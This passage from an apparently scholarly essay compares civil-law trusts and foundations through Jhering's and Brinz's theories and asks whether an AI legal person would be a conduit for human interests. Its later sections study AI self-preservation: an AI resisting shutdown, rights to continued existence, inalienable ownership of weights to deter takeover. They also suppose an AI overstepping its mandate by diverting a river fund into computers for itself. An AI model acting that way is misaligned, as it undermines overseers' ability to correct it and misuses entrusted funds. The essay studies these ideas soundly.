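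The code also solves the problem that defeated Jhering's account of foundations, which was that no patient could claim a bed. Any interested person may sue to make the trustee perform his or her obligations, so the code does not need to make the patients owners for the trust to be enforced.

Yet the old objection has survived the legislation. Quebec's drafters allowed property to exist without an owner but didn't change the law of obligations, and article 1371 requires an obligation to exist between persons. Beneficiaries can demand what they are due under the trust, so Smith asks who their debtor is. If the trustee is only an administrator, the only candidate left seems to be the trust. Lepaulle had written that beneficiaries have rights against the trust and that trustees owe duties to it, but he denied that it was a person. He argued that rights can either belong to somebody or be dedicated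 to a purpose. This is Brinz's distinction again, and it doesn't identify the beneficiaries' debtor.

Some Quebec lawyers, including Madeleine Cantin Cumyn, have concluded that the trust is itself a subject of rights, though she considered it something less than a full legal person. The courts have been inconsistent. In 2003 one held that a trust could not be a party to a lawsuit and that the proceedings were void, but in other cases trusts have appeared as parties without objection. Lepaulle later recommended that civil-law countries introduce the trust as a legal person. He admitted that this was the easy solution, which saddened him a little as a theorist and pleased him as an old practitioner.

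Smith prefers the Scottish approach, in which the trustee is the full owner but has two patrimonies, one private and one for the trust. The administrator would then be the donor's creditor and the supplier's debtor, but only as trustee, and the administrator's private creditors would still get nothing from the trust. This accounts for the donor's promise without a fictitious person or a subjectless right. The drawback is that the owner gets no benefit from owning. Jhering would have objected that this makes the guardian the owner of the child's house, but the drawback is perhaps acceptable for a hospital with no identifiable beneficiaries.

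### The German foundation

German legislators chose the juristic person. Section 80 of the Civil Code used to begin with how a foundation is created. The older text, reproduced in Regierungspräsidium Gießen's *Auszug aus dem Bürgerlichen Gesetzbuch* (2021), required an act by the founder and recognition by the state in which the foundation was to have its seat. The state had to recognise the foundation if the act met the formal requirements, the lasting pursuit of the purpose seemed secure, and the purpose did not endanger the common good.

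The current version, enacted by the Bundestag (2021) and in force since July 2023, opens by defining a foundation as a juristic person without members, equipped with property for the lasting fulfilment of a purpose set by the founder. The donor therefore owes 20,000 to the foundation, and the foundation owes 50,000 to the supplier, so each claim has a claimant.

But if we delete "juristic person" from the definition, we are left with property, a purpose and no members, which is what Brinz said was there. Swiss lawyers combine the two views even more openly. The Rechtswissenschaftliches Institut in Zurich defines a foundation as *Zweckvermögen* (purpose-property) with legal personality, although Brinz had introduced purpose-property to do without the personality. In Quebec, article 1257 lets the founder choose whether a foundation's property is an autonomous patrimony or the patrimony of a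 legal person. The founder is probably choosing between two sets of rules for running a hospital, since it would be strange if this choice decided whether an additional being came into existence.

Even when the law makes a foundation a person, someone must still be able to dispose of its property. According to a government bill that went before the Bundestag in 2021, the existing registers of foundations gave outsiders too little certainty, so board members repeatedly had to obtain official certificates to prove that they could act for the foundation. When somebody founds a hospital by will, the founder is dead before the foundation becomes a person, which happens only when the authority recognises it. *Das „Stiftungsvermögen“ im Zeitraum zwischen Tod des Stifters und Anerkennung der Stiftung* (Metz 2024) is a dissertation on the property during this period. Brinz could easily describe it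 as property that already belongs to a purpose, but a roofer who repaired the hospital in the meantime would still need to know whom to bill.

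## Would an AI person be only a conduit for human interests?

Suppose a legislature allows an AI system to own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. This AI person might still be only a conduit, meaning a legal person whose every right and duty exists for the sake of someone else's interests. For Jhering an ordinary company was a conduit, since its members are the ones who benefit from what it owns. A short argument suggests that an AI person could never be anything else:

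1. Rights protect interests.
2. Only human beings have interests that the law protects for their own sake.
3. So an AI person's rights must serve the interests of some human being.

The first premise is Jhering's definition of a right, and the second is his separate claim about who can enjoy things. If an AI had interests of its own, and the law let someone sue to protect them, Jhering's definition would make the AI a true beneficiary. It would be in the same position as the four-year-old who owns a house, except that it might not need a guardian.

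Others have used much the same definition to extend rights well beyond human beings. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, describe a view on which anything that holds a single right is a legal person. Combined with that definition, this view makes animals, foetuses, trees and rivers legal persons, because rules protect them. That seems too quick, since a rule against felling an old oak may exist for the sake of people who like to look at it. So we have to ask both whether the oak has interests and whether the law protects them for the oak's own sake.

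Kurki holds that treating something as a legal person presupposes that things can be good or bad for it. But meeting that condition may not be enough to have rights. The philosopher Joseph Raz denied that animals can have rights because he thought they lacked ultimate value, while Matthew Kramer thinks they can. Kurki points out that they disagree about ethics, not about what animals are like. The conduit argument's second premise is also probably false of animals. Many countries forbid cruelty to a dog even when its owner doesn't mind, and Kurki has argued that such laws already give animals some rights. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that AI systems in particular have no interests.

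### Could an AI have interests?

Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that machines only "simulate response" and do not suffer, and that no AI system has yet shown evidence of consciousness. People readily attribute feelings to machines with eyes, voices or names, so if a system moves its listeners by talking about its feelings, that may be better evidence about the listeners than about the system. Chesterman compares relying on such talk to giving a parrot legal standing for its eloquence. But the argument depends on the evidence so far, and Chesterman would reconsider if a machine showed consciousness, empathy and accountability over a sustained period.

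Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, agree that current language models are not persons by nature. They think later systems might be, because those systems could be sentient and able to govern themselves. Such a system would plausibly have a right to continue existing. They argue that the law could still require an off-switch, because a pause that saves the system's state and weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be reversed, unlike deletion.

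The question is harder for a system that has goals but perhaps no experiences. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) discuss AI that can pursue high-level goals through long and complex plans, and they say it need not be conscious. Switching it off would prevent it from achieving its goals, and Feinberg's test, which mentions aims as well as desires, might suggest that this is bad for the AI. But a chess program aims at checkmate in some sense, and nobody thinks that losing harms it. If interests require experience, a much more capable planner may have no more interests than the chess program. If frustrated aims are enough, we need to explain why the chess program's aims don't count. The view that interests require experience seems more plausible to most people, I suspect because the examples we know best are animals, but it is not obviously right.

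### One fund in three versions

Suppose an AI runs a fund of 500,000, which includes a cold store. In the first year the fund earns 60,000. Then the AI turns off the cooling by mistake and ruins 200,000 worth of a fishmonger's stock. If nobody has taken any money out, the fund contains 560,000, and paying the fishmonger leaves 360,000.

In version (a), the profits go to the founder. In version (b), the fund must be used to restore a river, and its terms name no beneficiary. In version (c), the money may be spent on keeping the AI running. The answers below are inferences from the three theories, none of which was written about machines.

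| | Fiction theory | Jhering | Brinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Founder's profit | The AI person holds the fund and pays. The founder enjoys the profits. | The founder is the real holder and enjoyer. The AI person pays outwardly, but the founder bears the loss. | If the founder can take the fund back, the founder owns it and pays. Otherwise nobody holds it, the founder enjoys it, and payment comes from the fund. |
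| (b) River | The AI person holds the fund and pays. The public enjoys the river. | People near the river enjoy it, but it is doubtful that they hold any right. Payment comes from the fund. | Nobody holds the fund, which belongs to its purpose. The public may enjoy the river. Payment comes from the fund. |
| (c) AI's upkeep | The AI person holds the fund and pays. The theory does not require anyone to enjoy it. | If the AI has interests, it holds, enjoys and pays. If it has none, a human must benefit from the upkeep or there is no real holder. Payment comes from the fund. | Nobody holds the fund, which belongs to the purpose of upkeep. The AI enjoys it only if it has interests. Payment comes from the fund. |

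Version (a) is clearly a conduit. The corporate mask spared a merchant from having to sue two hundred villagers, but the fishmonger would have only one founder to sue, so the AI person isn't needed for that. It mainly helps the founder by protecting the founder's other property from the fishmonger's claims.

Version (b) has the same difficulty as the widow's hospital. Jhering could point to the anglers and the people who live downstream, but unless the law lets them sue, they have an interest in the river without a right to the fund. German constitutional law has a similar problem. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, explain that the Federal Constitutional Court gives juristic persons basic rights by looking through them to the human beings behind them. Yet the court also gives basic rights to foundations, which have no one behind them in this way. Jhering's theory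 fits the court's reasoning about companies fairly well, but the foundations look more like Brinz's purpose-property.

The river itself may be the beneficiary, but Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) deny this in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* They argue that when a law makes a river a person, the real legal person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. A legislature can abolish that legal person by decree, but not the river. Kurki leaves more room for disagreement. New Zealand's statute on the Whanganui River calls it an indivisible and living whole with physical and metaphysical elements. Anyone who believes this has a reason to think that the river has interests, while others will probably see it as more like the hospital building.

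In Brinz's theory, the fund belongs to the purpose of restoring the river, whether or not anyone enjoys the result. The fund's rights would serve that purpose and need not protect anybody's interests, so his theory rejects the first premise of the conduit argument.

On Brinz's theory, too, the AI need not be a person. It can administer the fund as the hospital's managers administer the hospital. Computer programs already conclude trades, and Chesterman notes that the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises such dealings without treating the programs as persons. German law makes this more awkward because, as Forster and Rieder explain, someone who cannot hold rights under the Civil Code cannot make valid transactions either. If the AI acted as an agent and exceeded its authority, it would also have no assets of its own to pay for the mistake. A legislature could solve this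 by making the fund liable for whatever the AI does in running it, though someone would still need the power to replace a bad administrator.

Version (c) depends on whether upkeep benefits the AI or is only a means to something else. The cold store's compressor also needs electricity, but it does not benefit from it. One test is whether the fund's terms would allow a cheaper system to replace the AI and do the same work. If they would, the upkeep is a means. If the terms require this particular AI to keep running even at a loss, the founder has treated its survival as an end. Even then, the AI benefits only if it has interests, since a founder could also leave money to keep a clock wound for ever without benefiting the clock.

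A pet trust is easier in this respect because we don't doubt that a dog can enjoy its dinner. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) gives the example of Leona Helmsley, who tried to leave twelve million dollars to her dog, Trouble, before a judge reduced the sum to two million.

If the AI can enjoy anything, it is not a conduit in version (c). In Bekker's terms, it would be both disposer and enjoyer. It would also bear a real loss by paying the fishmonger. Suppose its upkeep costs 50,000 a year, which a fund of 500,000 covers by earning 60,000. The payment would leave 360,000, which at the same rate of return would earn only 43,200, or 6,800 too little. This would threaten the AI's existence, though probably not for some years.

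If the AI has no interests, Jhering would presumably treat the arrangement like the farmer's promise that benefited nobody. Brinz's theory would let the fund keep paying for a machine that does nothing but earn money for its own electricity. This is a weakness in Brinz's theory, because although a purpose does not need an owner, it is unclear why the law should protect one that benefits nobody.

Version (b) could also turn into version (c) without anyone changing the fund's terms. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own can quickly disappear in practice. An AI that restores a river might decide that the river needs better planning, and that this requires more computers. If it spent 300,000 of the remaining 360,000 on them, we would have trouble saying what the fund was for.

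### Rights for the sake of human safety

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, to organise legal relations between individuals, but it merely recognises natural persons, who already exist. Fictional persons in this sense are mostly conduits. The distinction has practical consequences for version (c). Alexander and Simon point out that a state can dissolve a corporate person at its discretion but cannot revoke a natural person's fundamental rights.

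Kurki distinguishes three purposes for which a legislature might make an AI a person: for the AI's own sake, so that it can take part in commerce, or so that someone is responsible when it does harm. Kurki also distinguishes how independently an AI acts from whether it has its own set of rights and duties. An AI could make every decision for a company while the members took all the profits. So evidence that AI systems act independently doesn't by itself show that they are more than conduits for human interests.

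Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights for a different reason, to protect human beings. At present a company may switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own. This gives the AI a reason to resist and the humans a reason to act first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it. If AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, the two sides could trade on a small scale, for instance computing power for a cancer cure. Over time both would have more to lose from a fight. Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be arbitrarily shut down would work less well, partly because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable.

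The law would grant these rights for the sake of human beings, but the reason for granting a right can differ from the interest the right protects. A government may feed its prisoners of war well so that the enemy will feed the soldiers it has captured, but the prisoners still get the food. Likewise, the AI's right to the computing power it has bargained for would serve the AI's goals. Otherwise, the AI would have no reason to keep the peace and the plan would fail. So this AI person would be a conduit only if having goals is not enough for having interests.

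*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. This ownership would be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity, in the hope that a secure AI would see no point in a violent takeover. If inalienable also means that creditors cannot seize the computers, the fishmonger may not be paid in full. Suppose that 450,000 of the 560,000 in version (c) consists of protected computers. The fishmonger can then collect only 110,000 and loses 90,000, even if the right makes people safer in general.

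### The electronic person

Few writers on AI apply Jhering or Brinz by name. Gruber's *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects* mentions Jhering in connection with the history of legal capacity, but only to say that new technology is now the greater embarrassment for jurists.

A fable that Novelli and colleagues borrow from Gustav Schwarz's *Rechtssubjekt und Rechtszweck* (1908) comes closest to Brinz's view. Some ancient philosophers wake up and see a streetcar. The first argues that every cart needs a horse, so a fictitious horse must be pulling this one. The second prefers past or future horses, and the third thinks the streetcar company is an organism whose will moves the cart. They eventually accept that it is a new kind of cart that doesn't need a horse. The first philosopher sounds like a follower of the fiction theory, the second like Jhering, who looks to future patients, and the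 third like Gierke. The horseless cart illustrates Brinz's idea of property without an owner.

The German debate has mostly been about the "electronic person", a status for robots that the European Parliament raised in 2017. Forster and Rieder conclude that a robot cannot be a right-holder on Savigny's view because it has no free will. This shows only that a robot is not a natural person, since Savigny allowed the law to create artificial ones. Forster and Rieder think that a legislature could give robots partial legal capacity, limited to the rights and duties they need to deal with others. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) carried a similar proposal for a "halfway" status. Hawighorst's *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is a book on the possible grounds for recognising electronic persons.

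Wendehorst (2020), in *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, rejects the electronic person because the machine would need its own assets to pay for the harm it did, and once it had them, a new kind of company would be the more natural solution. Forster and Rieder regard such a company as a detour that would add problems of company law. But Wendehorst's argument is close to Brinz's thinking, because the fishmonger needs a fund that can pay and doesn't particularly need an electronic person.

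### Is a conduit harmless?

Companies are also conduits for human interests, and we seem to manage with them partly because we can usually find the people who profit from them and can sometimes make them pay. It is reasonable to argue from this that it may not matter much if AI persons are conduits too, but the argument depends partly on whether we could do the same with the people who profit from AI persons.

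If the founder in version (a) had put in only 50,000 and had taken out the 60,000 in profits before the fish spoiled, the fishmonger would receive 50,000 and lose 150,000. The founder would be 10,000 ahead. Chesterman worries that AI personhood would let people "hide behind synthetic fronts" in this way, and adds that if the AI owned nothing, an award of damages would be "an empty formality".

An ordinary company with limited liability could produce exactly the same figures, so the problem is not unique to AI persons. But Chesterman thinks the comparison with companies fails, because a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings, while an AI's actions may be opaque even to the people who made it. Courts can also disregard a company's separate personality when its owners use it for fraud. That remedy helps little if the founder is anonymous, or if the people involved did nothing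 worse than trust the AI with the cooling.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI agents that support themselves and have no identifiable owner. It suggests making them legal persons, on the model of maritime law, which lets a court arrest and try a ship. On Alexander and colleagues' reading, the maritime procedure only lets the court decide who gets the property when the owner is absent or unknown, and does not hold the ship responsible. If they are right, a court could pay the fishmonger out of an ownerless AI's fund without calling the AI a person.

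Either way, the fund has to contain assets. Chesterman would require financial security against possible harms. Forster and Rieder discuss compulsory insurance or a liability fund paid for by manufacturers and operators, though they warn that such a fund may become insolvent. In version (a), a court might at least recover some of the founder's 60,000. In versions (b) and (c), there may be no human who profited, so the money to compensate the fishmonger has to be set aside before the fish spoils.
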